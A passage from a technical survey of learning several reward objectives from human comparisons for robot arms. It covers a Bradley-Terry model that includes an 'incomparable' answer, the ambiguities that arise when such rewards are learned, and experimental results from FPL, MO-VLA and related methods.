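- *Incomparable*: none of the other three answers fits.

In the running example, policies A, B, C and D score (10, 1), (4, 4), (1, 10) and (3, 3) for speed and safety. Someone who won't trade speed against safety would say that B is better than D and that A and C are incomparable. Christiano's method discards "incomparable" answers, which are the most direct evidence that speed and safety conflict.

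Psychologists have found some support for treating "incomparable" as a meaningful answer. Drago and colleagues cite Tversky and Shafir (1992), who showed that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. In a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose.

However, people also defer for other reasons. Dhar found in 1997 that people defer more often when the options are similarly attractive, which is closer to judging them equal. A rater may also be confused, or the video may be unclear. In B-Pref, the scripted teacher that skips questions skips them when both clips are poor. A learner that treated those skips as evidence of conflicting objectives would infer a conflict that doesn't exist. The interface therefore needs to let raters distinguish "I can't see the difference" from "each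 is better in its own way".

### From one utility to several

The theory behind the fourth answer comes from economics. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who can't rank every pair of options. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because it describes real people badly and isn't convincing even as an ideal. One of his theorems was false as first stated, but Aumann (1964) showed that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the person's preferences.

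Drago and colleagues credit Efe Ok's 2002 work with representing incomplete preferences by several utility functions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) extends this to gambles, under a mild condition on the possible outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes such preferences as unanimity among several complete rankings, as if the person were a committee.

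The set of utilities may not correspond to a short list of objectives. Suppose someone's two utilities are speed and safety. Adding their average as a third utility changes none of the answers, because the average rises whenever both speed and safety rise. Drago and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows the number of objectives. Finding the smallest number that explains a set of answers is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

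### A Bradley-Terry model with four answers

Their *multi-objective Bradley-Terry model* gives each answer a score. Let δ be the list of differences between the two clips' total rewards, with one entry for each of the d objectives. The scores are

first better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
equal: α
incomparable: γ × √(Σᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²) + β,

where δ̄ is the average of the differences. The square root measures how unevenly the first clip's advantages are spread over the objectives. The number γ, called the *conflict sensitivity*, sets how strongly this unevenness affects the person. The numbers α and β set how readily they say "equal" and "incomparable" in general. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials.

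For example, take two objectives with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0. If the first clip is 2 points better on both objectives, the four scores are 2, −2, 0.5 and 0. "First better" then has a probability of

e² / (e² + e⁻² + e^0.5 + e⁰) = 7.39 / 10.17 ≈ 0.73.

If the first clip is instead 2 points faster and 2 points less safe, the differences cancel in the first two scores, so both become 0. The incomparability score rises to √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, which gives "incomparable" a probability of 0.82. The table shows two more cases.

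| Difference (speed, safety) | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| (2, −2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| (2, 0) | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

In the last row, the first clip is faster and equally safe, so it dominates the second, but the model wrongly gives "incomparable" the highest probability. This happens because the formula raises that probability whenever the advantage is uneven across objectives, even if no objective gets worse. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, a conflict sensitivity below about 0.71 prevents this error. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the probabilities in the last row are 0.40 for "first better" and 0.30 for "incomparable".

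However, lowering the sensitivity can make the model favour one clip when neither dominates the other. At 0.5, if the first clip is 7 points faster and 1 point less safe, the model assigns a probability of 0.52 to "first better" and 0.44 to "incomparable". The model adds up the differences, which implies an exchange rate between speed and safety that strict dominance doesn't require. With three objectives, the sensitivity must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61 to satisfy all the requirements, and with four or more, no value satisfies them.

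The formula also shows exactly what is lost by discarding incomparable answers. Among the clear choices alone, the probability of "first better" is

1 / (1 + exp(−(δ₁ + … + δ_d))),

which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the sum of the objectives as its reward. If people answer as this model assumes, a method that keeps only clear choices can still learn the sum correctly. But A and C both have a sum of 11, so it can't tell them apart. The incomparable answers contain the missing information, that A and C are good in different ways.

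### Why the model is hard to fit

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the reward difference. If the reward is also a weighted sum of known features, the loss has no false minima, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no reasonable model with the fourth answer, "incomparable", has this property when there are two or more objectives. They call a model reasonable if its most likely answer is a clear preference when one clip is far better on every objective, "equal" when the clips are the same, and "incomparable" when each clip is far better on at least one objective.

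The table shows why the loss for the answer "incomparable" is not convex. The loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20 at a difference of (2, −2) and, by symmetry, the same at (−2, 2). At the midpoint, (0, 0), it is 1.54, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. We can learn from the answer that each clip is better on one objective, but not which clip is faster, so both differences explain the answer equally well.

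Answers that neither behaviour is better make it possible to separate the objectives, but they also make the fitting problem harder, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor fit. If it finds the best fit, the bound on the error in its predicted answers shrinks with more comparisons. If it finds only a local minimum, the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data.

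With two objectives, an algorithm can find the best fit by trying different combinations of assumptions about which objective favours the first clip in each incomparable pair. Each combination gives a convex problem, and only combinations that are consistent need to be tried. With 100 incomparable answers and three features, there are at most 4,951 of these problems. With 25 features, the limit is about 10²³, so the method is practical only for very simple rewards. No efficient method is known for three objectives.

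### Two objectives: almost identified

Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, several vector rewards may explain the answers equally well. Drago and colleagues work out which ones, assuming that each objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the clips differ in enough ways. With k features, the second assumption requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between clips, or 325 for 25 features.

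With two objectives, two ambiguities remain. The first is which learned reward is speed and which is safety. The answers can't show this, but an engineer can find out by training a policy on each reward and watching the robot.

The second is the scale of the conflict. Frequent "incomparable" answers could come from a sensitive person judging mild conflicts or a tolerant person judging severe ones. The learner has to choose a value for the conflict sensitivity, and an incorrect value stretches or shrinks the differences between the objectives. If it chooses twice the true value, each policy's learned scores are half as far from that policy's average as the true scores are. A's scores become (7.75, 3.25) instead of (10, 1), and C's become (3.25, 7.75).

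This restricts the trade-offs that the robot can offer. If a user puts all the weight on the learned speed reward, the robot in effect optimises 75% true speed and 25% true safety. The learned weights cover only true weights between 25% and 75%, so the robot never offers a policy that is best only when speed counts for 90%. Every policy found with positive weights is still Pareto-optimal, but the set may lack both ends of the front.

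Choosing too low a sensitivity is worse. If the chosen value is half the true one, full weight on learned speed corresponds to true weights of 1.5 on speed and −0.5 on safety, which would reward the robot for being unsafe. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a value at least as high as the true sensitivity, which requires knowing an upper limit for it. For two objectives, 0.71 is such a limit if the person never tends to call a dominating clip incomparable.

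Even with the correct sensitivity, the guarantee covers only policies that maximise a weighted sum, so it leaves out B.

### Three objectives: infinitely many explanations

A robot arm usually has to balance at least three objectives, such as speed, safety and smoothness. With that many objectives, the person's answers fit infinitely many vector rewards, even if the learner knows the conflict sensitivity.

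The model's predictions for a pair of clips depend only on the sum of the differences in their scores and how uneven those differences are. Suppose the first clip scores 3 points higher than the second on speed and the same on safety and smoothness, a difference of (3, 0, 0). Another vector reward might give the same pair a difference of (−1, 2, 2), meaning that the first clip is slower but safer and smoother. Both differences have a sum of 3 and an unevenness of √6 ≈ 2.45. The model therefore predicts the same answers under both rewards, although the first clip dominates under one and the clips conflict under the other.

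More comparisons don't remove the problem, because the same change can apply to every clip at once. The vector rewards can rotate or flip around the line on which all objectives are equal. With two objectives, the only such change is a swap, but with three, the vectors can rotate by any angle.

The learned rewards may then be mixtures that no user would recognise. In the example above, putting all the weight on the third learned reward corresponds to true weights of 2/3 on speed, 2/3 on safety and −1/3 on smoothness. Suppose the robot could become 2.9 points faster, 2.9 points safer and 12 points smoother. Under these weights the change is worth

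2/3 × 2.9 + 2/3 × 2.9 − 1/3 × 12 ≈ −0.13,

so the robot would reject an improvement on all three objectives.

Drago and colleagues put a limit on this damage for three objectives. No other policy can beat a learned one on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective, and they prove that no smaller limit holds in general. In the example, smoothness has the largest range, 12 points, so the limit is 3 points.

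Balanced weights are safer because the answers always identify the sum of the objectives, so the policy for equal weights is correct. Any policy trained with weights close enough to equal is also Pareto-optimal. With three objectives, for instance, one learned reward can have up to two-thirds of the weight if the other two share the rest equally. With more than three, there are no guarantees for policies trained with weights far from equal. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four answers can never identify more than a few objectives satisfactorily.

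An engineer working on a robot arm therefore shouldn't label three learned rewards "speed", "safety" and "smoothness" and connect them to three sliders. Users could instead choose by watching the resulting behaviours, but some of the more extreme ones might be worse than necessary in every respect. Asking about each objective separately would remove the ambiguity but would require more questions.

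### A test in a small gridworld

The only demonstration so far uses a 5 × 5 grid, with no robot and no human answers. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The three objectives are to reach the bottom-right cell, to reach the top row, and to keep away from cells next to obstacles. The first two conflict because the agent can't be in both places at once.

Drago and colleagues collected 2,000 runs of 20 steps and drew 5,000 pairs from them. A scripted expert labelled each pair according to the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model. They gave the learner the expert's true conflict sensitivity, which removed the scale problem. They repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the learned rewards.

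With two objectives, the learner recovered the target reward almost exactly and correctly learned that higher rows were better. With three, it mixed the objectives. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two rewards, and the reward for reaching the top row was also positive at the target. This mixing matches the theory, and averaging over runs may hide some of it, because each run can settle on a different rotation.

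The experiment shows that the equations behave as expected when the expert follows them. It doesn't test whether people use "incomparable" in the way the model assumes, or whether the method works with a neural network that must find its own features. Drago and colleagues also don't report policies trained on the learned rewards. Their theoretical error for policies shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, and the extra term from poor fits remains. They expect that a more careful analysis could improve this rate.

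### When the person weighs the objectives silently

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, make the opposite assumption, that the person always chooses a clip after combining the objectives with fixed weights. The answers follow the same weighted Bradley-Terry formula as in Pb-MORL, except that the weight vector w is hidden from the learner. The method estimates a *cone* of plausible weight vectors, draws weights from it, trains a policy for each and keeps those that no other policy dominates.

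Cherukuri and Lala state that this recovers an approximation of the whole Pareto front, with an error of at most ε, from a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε² for d objectives. This claim doesn't follow from their assumptions. If one person has one weight vector, more data shrinks the cone towards the direction of that vector, because the answers contain no information about other trade-offs.

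The running example is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose a person weights speed at 0.6 and safety at 0.4. Once the estimate is accurate, A scores highest under every weight vector in the cone, so the method returns only A. C is also on the Pareto front, so according to the theorem the returned set should contain a policy whose weighted score is within ε of C's. But under this person's weights, A scores 6.4 and C scores 4.6, and more data does not reduce this gap of 1.8.

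The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that different subsets of the data reveal the extreme directions of the cone. That would require answers given under different weights and a way to tell which answers belong together. Unlabelled answers from several people don't provide both.

The method also doesn't learn the objectives from people, only how much each one counts. To estimate w, it needs the vector returns of both clips, so somebody must already have written a reward for speed and another for safety.

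The proof also doesn't support the stated number of comparisons, which is proportional to 1/ε². It first bounds the error in the loss by ε′, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε′². It then sets ε′ proportional to ε², so the number needed is proportional to 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, that is a factor of 10,000 instead of 100. Standard results on logistic regression support the 1/ε² rate for estimating a single weight vector, so a better proof could probably repair this part. The matching lower bound assumes that the pairs are drawn at random, although the theorem is stated for any algorithm, including one that chooses its questions.

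The experiments fit this reading. In a simulated thermostat that balanced energy use against comfort, the true weights were (0.3, 0.7) and the average estimate was (0.23, 0.77). When Cherukuri and Lala stopped drawing different weights from the cone, the method found exactly one Pareto-optimal policy every time.

They also compared the method with simpler ones. Ordinary logistic regression estimated the weights about as accurately as the cone method, with a total error of 0.139 against 0.136, but produced a single policy. The policies from the cone had a spread of 0.33, whereas policies trained on random weights had a spread of 4.50. Random weights also need no human answers, so they are a better way to explore the front if the rewards for the objectives are already known. A person's comparisons are useful for estimating which trade-off that person wants.

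## Does multi-objective feedback work on real robot arms?

On real robot arms, policies trained on separate judgements of speed, care and other criteria have clearly outperformed policies trained on overall judgements. There is less evidence that users can choose between trade-offs with the first kind of policy, because researchers mostly asked for behaviour that was good in every respect.

### Judging each aspect of a run separately

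The main evidence comes from Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), which Torne and colleagues tested on a real Franka arm. LEMUR's human teachers judged only a simulated running robot.

In FPL, annotators watch videos of two complete runs side by side. For each aspect of the behaviour, called an *axis*, they choose the better run or call the two equal. In a task where the robot moves toast from a tray to a plate, the annotators named their own axes, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating. In the other three tasks, the researchers fixed the axes in advance.

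One reward model learns all the axes. It is a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, with 4 billion parameters. Its input is a question such as "What is the score for speed?", followed by images from two cameras at regular intervals during the run. At each of these moments, the model outputs a number based on everything it has seen so far. The sum of these numbers is the run's score on that axis:

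R(run, axis) = g(images up to moment 1, axis) + g(images up to moment 2, axis) + …

Training applies the Bradley-Terry model to each judgement separately, using the difference between the two runs' scores on the axis being judged. The program drops judgements of "equal".

The model takes the axis as an input in ordinary words, so it can use what it learns about "fast" to score "speed". This matters when people choose their own words. The toast annotators used 41 labels for essentially six topics, and with a separate reward model for each axis, someone would have had to merge the synonyms first.

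### A policy that takes target scores as an input

FPL's policy starts from π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements, and its developers have already trained it on many robot demonstrations. FPL turns it into a *reward-conditioned policy*, which also takes target scores as an input:

1. The reward model scores every recorded run on each axis.
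2. The program rescales the scores so that each axis has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It adds each run's scores to the written instruction. For folding shorts, the instruction might include "Fast: 1.2, Smooth: 1.2".
4. The policy learns to reproduce the actions in each run, given the images and this instruction.
5. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for high scores.

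Step 4 is ordinary imitation, so it avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which is slow on a real robot. Poor runs are still useful, because the policy learns to associate them with low scores. Without the scores, it would imitate good and bad runs alike.

The robot then performs the task with the new policy, annotators compare the new runs, and both models train again. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators at first judged mostly whether each fold happened. Once folding was reliable, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment.

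### Results on the Franka arm

The table shows success rates on the four real tasks, with about 20 runs per method on each. "Filtered imitation" copies the demonstrations and the robot's own successful runs. The two "overall judgement" methods train the policy as FPL does but learn a single reward. One uses the same number of pairs of runs as FPL, and the other aims for the same number of judgements.

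| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered imitation | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall judgement, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall judgement, same number of judgements | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, filtered imitation. Part of this gap comes from the cube task, in which the robot has to put a cube into one of three bowls. The operator specifies the bowl by asking for a high score on that bowl's axis. The other methods don't take this input, so they can only match the target by chance, about a third of the time. Without this task, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for filtered imitation.

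On the shorts task, FPL leads the best alternative by 25 points, with a standard error of about 15, so that result could be due to chance. The leads on the other tasks are all more than twice their standard errors.

The toast task shows why overall judgements can fail. In one run the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another use the spatula but drop the toast. Annotators had no clear basis for preferring either run overall, and the policies trained on their answers succeeded at most 10% of the time. On the table task, methods that learned only from success and failure put the plates in the right places but often dropped them.

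Three of the paper's authors collected the data and preferences. People who know less about the method might choose vaguer axes or judge them less consistently.

### The cost of more detailed feedback

For the toast task, annotators using FPL compared 295 pairs of runs and made 1,477 judgements, or about five per pair. They made each judgement a measured 1.85 times as fast as an overall judgement, because they watched the videos once and then answered several questions. At that rate, five judgements on one pair take about 2.7 times as long as one overall judgement.

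The difference made a fully matched comparison impractical for the shorts. With ten axes and 239 pairs, the team would have needed 2,390 overall judgements. They stopped at 1,336, which had already taken them longer than FPL's judgements.

### What do the separate axes contribute?

FPL's advantage doesn't come from the number of judgements. Collecting several times as many overall judgements raised the average success rate on the real tasks only from 33% to 34%.

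It is harder to tell whether the policy needs separate scores or whether the benefit comes from asking people clearer questions. The *weighted regression* baseline combines FPL's learned scores into one number per run, but Torne and colleagues tried it only in simulation. In a task where the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either, the baseline succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for FPL.

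However, weighted regression also trains the policy differently. It imitates higher-scoring runs more strongly instead of including scores in the policy's input. The weight is an exponential of the total score, so a run that scores 5 points higher counts 148 times as much, and a few runs may dominate the training. The method based on overall judgements had no separate axes but trained its policy the same way as FPL, and it succeeded 79% of the time. Its 5-percentage-point gap with FPL is within the margin of error. On this task, how the policy was trained seems to have mattered much more than the number of axes.

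A better control would average FPL's axis scores and give the policy that average as its only target score. The benefit would come from the clearer questions if this policy did as well as FPL, and from keeping the scores separate if it did no better than a policy trained on overall judgements.

A second simulated task gives better evidence for separate scores. The robot had to place a nut on the right-hand of two pegs as quickly as possible. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, FPL produced fast placements on the right, a combination absent from the data:

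| Method | Success on right peg | Steps taken | Successes per 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression | 90% | 334 | 0.81 |
| Overall judgement, same number of judgements | 95% | 392 | 0.73 |
| FPL | 100% | 253 | 1.19 |

A single score can't express this request because it doesn't separate the speed of the left-peg runs from their target. The same FPL policy could also place the nut on the left peg when the operator changed the target scores. The policy trained on overall judgements could place it there too, with a 96% success rate, but it remained slow.

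These simulated policies were small networks trained from scratch on exact positions instead of camera images. The result shows that a policy can combine axes, but not that a large model on a real arm will do so reliably.

Separate scores may also be unnecessary if people explain their overall judgements. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every large box in the comparisons is red and every small one is blue, the reward model can learn to give red boxes higher rewards. The annotator can prevent this by adding a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box".

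Their method represents the reason for a person's choice and each run as vectors. It splits each run's vector into a part that points in the reason's direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the choice, and one version also makes the remainder contribute equally to both runs' rewards. In simulated arm tasks, this made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate when conditions changed, such as when colours were swapped. The method still learns one reward per task, so it clarifies what people meant but doesn't let a user change the trade-off.

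### Why FPL does not produce a Pareto set

FPL lets a user ask for a score on each axis, but that combination of scores may be impossible, and the resulting behaviour is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal.

Suppose the data contain equal numbers of runs of policies A, B, C and D from the running example. After rescaling, their scores for speed and safety are:

| Policy | Original scores | Rescaled scores |
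|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | (1.6, −1.0) |
| B | (4, 4) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| C | (1, 10) | (−1.0, 1.6) |
| D | (3, 3) | (−0.4, −0.4) |

A user who asks for (1.6, 1.6) wants a robot as fast as A and as safe as C. In the peg task, a similar request worked because the robot could physically move quickly to either peg. If speed and safety conflict, no policy can meet the request. The network will still output an action, but its training doesn't determine which compromise the user gets.

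A user who asks for (−0.4, −0.4) will probably get behaviour like D, although B is both faster and safer. The policy has learned to match the requested scores, and nothing in that training teaches it to replace a dominated behaviour with a better one. Asking for high scores makes a dominated behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. Torne and colleagues list choosing the target scores automatically as future work.

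A similar problem arises in *Bayesian optimisation*, which chooses what to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues point out in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) that a search guided only by the user's preferences can return a solution even though a nearby one dominates it. Their method finds a solution the user likes, then improves it locally until it is close to the Pareto front. With FPL, an engineer could run the policy with many target scores, measure what the robot achieves, and discard the dominated results, but this would require many extra runs on the robot.

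The real tasks also give little information about trade-offs. Almost everyone wants toast that is clean, undamaged and neatly plated, so the team could ask for high scores on all three. They did not test whether a user could trade a chosen amount of speed for gentler movement.

### Adding weights to a vision-language-action model

*MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) is closer to the Pareto-set methods because its policy takes weights for the objectives as an input, but it has been tested only in simulation. Training has two stages. First, a vision-language model and a small network that outputs actions learn to imitate demonstrations. Then the vision-language model stays fixed while multi-objective reinforcement learning trains the action network to respond to different weights.

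The weights w enter the action network through *feature-wise linear modulation*, which rescales and shifts its internal signals h:

new h = δ(w) × h + β(w).

At the start of the second stage, δ is close to 1 and β is close to 0 for all weights, so the robot keeps the skills it learned by imitation. Training then adjusts δ and β so that different weights lead to different behaviour. A penalty for departing from the imitation policy is strong at first and weakens gradually. Without this penalty, the success rate fluctuated widely.

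The two objectives are efficiency, which rewards finishing the task quickly, and safety, which rewards small, smooth movements. A programmer wrote both rewards, so the method doesn't learn from human judgements. A language model converts the user's words into weights. For example, "Open the drawer carefully" becomes 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety.

Yang and colleagues tested MO-VLA on eight Meta-World tasks. The table compares it with the first-stage imitation policy and with iRe-VLA, which fine-tunes the same kind of model on a single reward for completing the task:

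| Task | Imitation | iRe-VLA | MO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a window | 70% | 84% | 89% |
| Open a drawer | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| Use a hammer | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| Close a drawer | 55% | 89% | 81% |
| Open a door | 65% | 84% | 79% |
| Close a tap | 60% | 90% | 96% |
| Open a tap | 80% | 92% | 100% |

MO-VLA's average success rate is 90%, compared with 88% for iRe-VLA, so responding to different weights didn't noticeably reduce success. The two methods use different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the small lead is not evidence that using several objectives helps.

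On the drawer-opening task, the team also tried five instructions, from "rapidly" to "precisely". As the instructions changed, MO-VLA's behaviour shifted steadily from efficient to safe, and at the two extremes it came close to policies trained for a single objective. FPL's real tasks didn't test this kind of control. But the safety score is based on small, smooth movements and doesn't include contact force, so a good safety score doesn't show that the arm would be safe near a person.

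The evidence for how MO-VLA adds the weights is weaker. Performance fell sharply when the team instead supplied the weights as extra inputs to the action network, but they also reset that network to random values, which erased everything it had learned by imitation. Setting only the new connections to zero would have preserved those skills and made the comparison fair.

### Do these models follow preferences stated in words?

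In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether vision-language-action models perform a task the way a user tells them to. They used 37 preferences, such as avoiding part of a table or holding a mug by its handle. They scored how well each run satisfied the preference as 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and counted the score only if the robot completed the task.

The best of the six models was π0.5, the one FPL builds on. When preferences concerned how to perform a skill, it completed every task, but its average satisfaction was 25%. When they concerned motion, it completed 97.5% of tasks, and its average satisfaction was again a quarter of its completion rate. These results are consistent with π0.5 earning the lowest non-zero score on every successful run and largely ignoring the preference.

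Further training on demonstrations of the preferences raised satisfaction across all types to 82%, but satisfaction fell to 28% when the objects were in unfamiliar layouts. After learning two preferences separately, the policy satisfied them together only 25% of the time. This suggests that FPL's success at combining speed with a new target may not be typical, though the two methods learn from different data and can only be compared roughly.

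### Other physical robots that learn several criteria

Rating a robot on several criteria can help even when the ratings are combined into one reward. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a Kinova arm to peel fruit and vegetables. One expert rated the thickness of the peel twice per second of each run and gave the whole run a score for qualities such as smoothness and continuity. A weighted sum of the two ratings then guided small corrections to a policy learned by imitation.

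| Training | Success on apples | Success on potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 80% |
| Corrections based on thickness | 40% | 60% |
| Corrections based on the overall score | 0% | 60% |
| Corrections based on both | 100% | 100% |

Using either rating alone made the robot perform worse than no correction. Each figure comes from only five trials, so the 95% confidence interval for a perfect result extends down to 57%. The large differences on apples are more convincing than the smaller ones on potatoes. The weights were fixed for each type of produce, so a user couldn't ask for thinner but less even peel.

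*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead learns an order of priority. Its Kinova arm washes a person in bed and may touch several parts of the body at once. Reducing the force on the stomach can increase it on the shoulder. The controller deals with the most important objective first, then uses only the remaining freedom of movement for the next one.

When a person says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers its force limit for the stomach and moves away. To avoid experimenting on the person's body, it tries different priority orders in a simulation of the person and the robot, then resumes with the best one. Seven of eight participants preferred this method to a simpler one that reordered priorities according to how far each force exceeded its limit. None of the participants had visible mobility limitations, so the study doesn't show how well the method suits the people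 most likely to need it.

In a separate test, 10 of 11 participants preferred describing their discomfort to stating a change in newtons. This supports the concern that people would struggle to answer questions under exact numerical weights. *TacStyle* (2026) also avoids asking for numbers. It learns from a few labelled examples, such as the gentlest and most forceful ways of doing a task, and a language model uses the user's words to select a style in between. Its tests included real tasks that relied on touch, so it covers behaviour that video comparisons can easily miss.

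The closest physical test of learning a Pareto set from people used a leg exoskeleton instead of an arm. In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026), the algorithm began by treating every possible controller as Pareto-optimal and used the wearer's feedback on each objective to narrow the set. For every participant, controllers in the final set dominated those that the model predicted to be worst, though this is an easy test to pass. The model also correctly predicted the order of nearly all pairs of new controllers on both objectives, which is stronger evidence.

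Adjusting the weights on objectives can also help on real robots, even without human comparisons. *AMOR* (2025) trained a policy with seven objectives for a two-legged robot. The real robot was much jerkier than the simulated one, and the team reduced the jerkiness by increasing the weight on smoothness, without retraining the policy. An engineer could do the same for an arm that moves well in simulation but shakes in reality.

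## How is one behaviour chosen from the set?

A robot runs one policy at a time, so someone has to choose one from the set. When the set is too large to look through, a program can ask the user to make a few comparisons and infer how much weight they give each objective. Researchers disagree about when to ask. Some compute the whole set first, while others ask during training and concentrate on the policies the user seems to want.

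### Each answer narrows the weights

Suppose the program knows every policy's scores, and the user judges by a weighted sum with an unknown weight w on speed. The user sees two behaviours. The first is faster by s points, and the second is safer by f points. The user prefers the first if ws is greater than (1 − w)f, which means

w > f / (s + f).

In the running example, policies A, B and C score (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10) for speed and safety. A is 9 points faster than C and 9 points less safe, so a user who prefers A must have a weight on speed above 0.5. One answer rules out half of the possible weights. Other pairs cut the range elsewhere:

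| Question | The user prefers the first policy if w is above |
|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.33 |
| A or C? | 0.50 |
| B or C? | 0.67 |

B is never the best policy under a weighted sum, but asking someone to compare it with C still helps estimate their weights. Someone who prefers both A and B to C has a weight on speed above 0.67.

In general, if a user prefers a policy with scores v₁ to one with scores v₂, then w · (v₁ − v₂) > 0, where w is now the whole weight vector. With two objectives, the weight vectors that satisfy this inequality fill a half-plane, and the program discards the other half. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line.

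People make mistakes, so most programs lower the probability of weights that conflict with a person's choice instead of discarding them. If all values of w are equally likely at first, choosing A over C raises the probability that w is above 0.5 from 50% to 92% under the Bradley-Terry model.

The program could instead ask users to score each policy. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) argues against this because people find it unnatural to express preferences as numbers, and their scores change with their mood. Comparisons are usually more consistent over time.

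### When no weights fit the answers

A user who likes B best will choose it over both A and C. Choosing B over A requires a weight on speed below 0.33, and choosing B over C requires one above 0.67, so no weight fits both answers. A Bradley-Terry fit would give a weight of 0.5, at which each answer has a probability of only 18% and counts as a probable mistake. The robot would then run A or C, both of which the user rejected.

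Choosing B requires a different rule. The Chebyshev rule ranks policies only by their largest weighted shortfall. Under this rule, preferring B to A puts the weight on speed below 0.6, and preferring B to C puts it above 0.4, so any weight between the two now fits both answers. The welfare formula of Siddique and colleagues can also favour B.

A more flexible option is to learn the user's utility for each vector of scores without assuming a formula, commonly with a *Gaussian process*. This statistical model gives similar utilities to policies with similar scores and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It can fit a peak at B, but it could also rate policy D, at (3, 3), almost as highly as B, so the program should remove dominated policies first.

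### How many comparisons identify a user's weights?

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) show theoretically that the number of comparisons needed to choose a behaviour grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference in value that the user can notice. Doubling the number of objectives therefore roughly doubles the number of comparisons, while a user who can notice differences one-tenth as large needs only a few more comparisons per objective.

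Their method measures how much better one policy is than another by diluting the better one. For a user with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety, it works as follows:

1. Find the best policy for each objective alone, here A and C, and ask which the user prefers. This user chooses A, which is worth 6.4 to them, while C is worth 4.6.
2. Offer C against a gamble that runs A with probability α and otherwise does nothing. The gamble is worth 6.4α.
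3. Raise α if the user prefers C and lower it if they prefer the gamble, halving the range each time. The user can no longer tell the options apart when α is about 0.72. Seven questions locate this point to within 0.01.
4. Solve 0.72 × (value of A) = (value of C) together with the condition that the weights sum to one. The solution is 0.6 and 0.4.

The answer to "A or C?" alone could not have shown this, because it gives only the direction of the preference.

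The method suits a robot arm less well than the formula suggests. It assumes that doing nothing scores zero on every objective. An arm that never moves scores zero for speed but is perfectly safe, so an engineer would have to find another behaviour that scores zero on both speed and safety. The method also assumes weighted sums, a known model of the environment, and a user who always judges correctly when they can notice a difference. The upper bound on the loss in value shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so reducing it tenfold requires a user who can notice differences a thousand times smaller.

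Shao and colleagues also consider what to show the user. A single clip can mislead, because a policy whose runs vary randomly between excellent and terrible may happen to look excellent. They propose showing a short list of runs with their probabilities, chosen so that the average scores match the policy's exactly. For example, the user might see that one route to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the underground always takes an hour. With k objectives, the list never needs more than k + 1 runs, so three are enough for speed and safety.

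### Weights from a demonstration, a comparison or a sentence

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, tested weight inference with people. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object and has five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. They trained one weight-conditioned policy for 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses and then stopped changing it. Adapting the robot to a user meant finding only five numbers, which they did in three ways:

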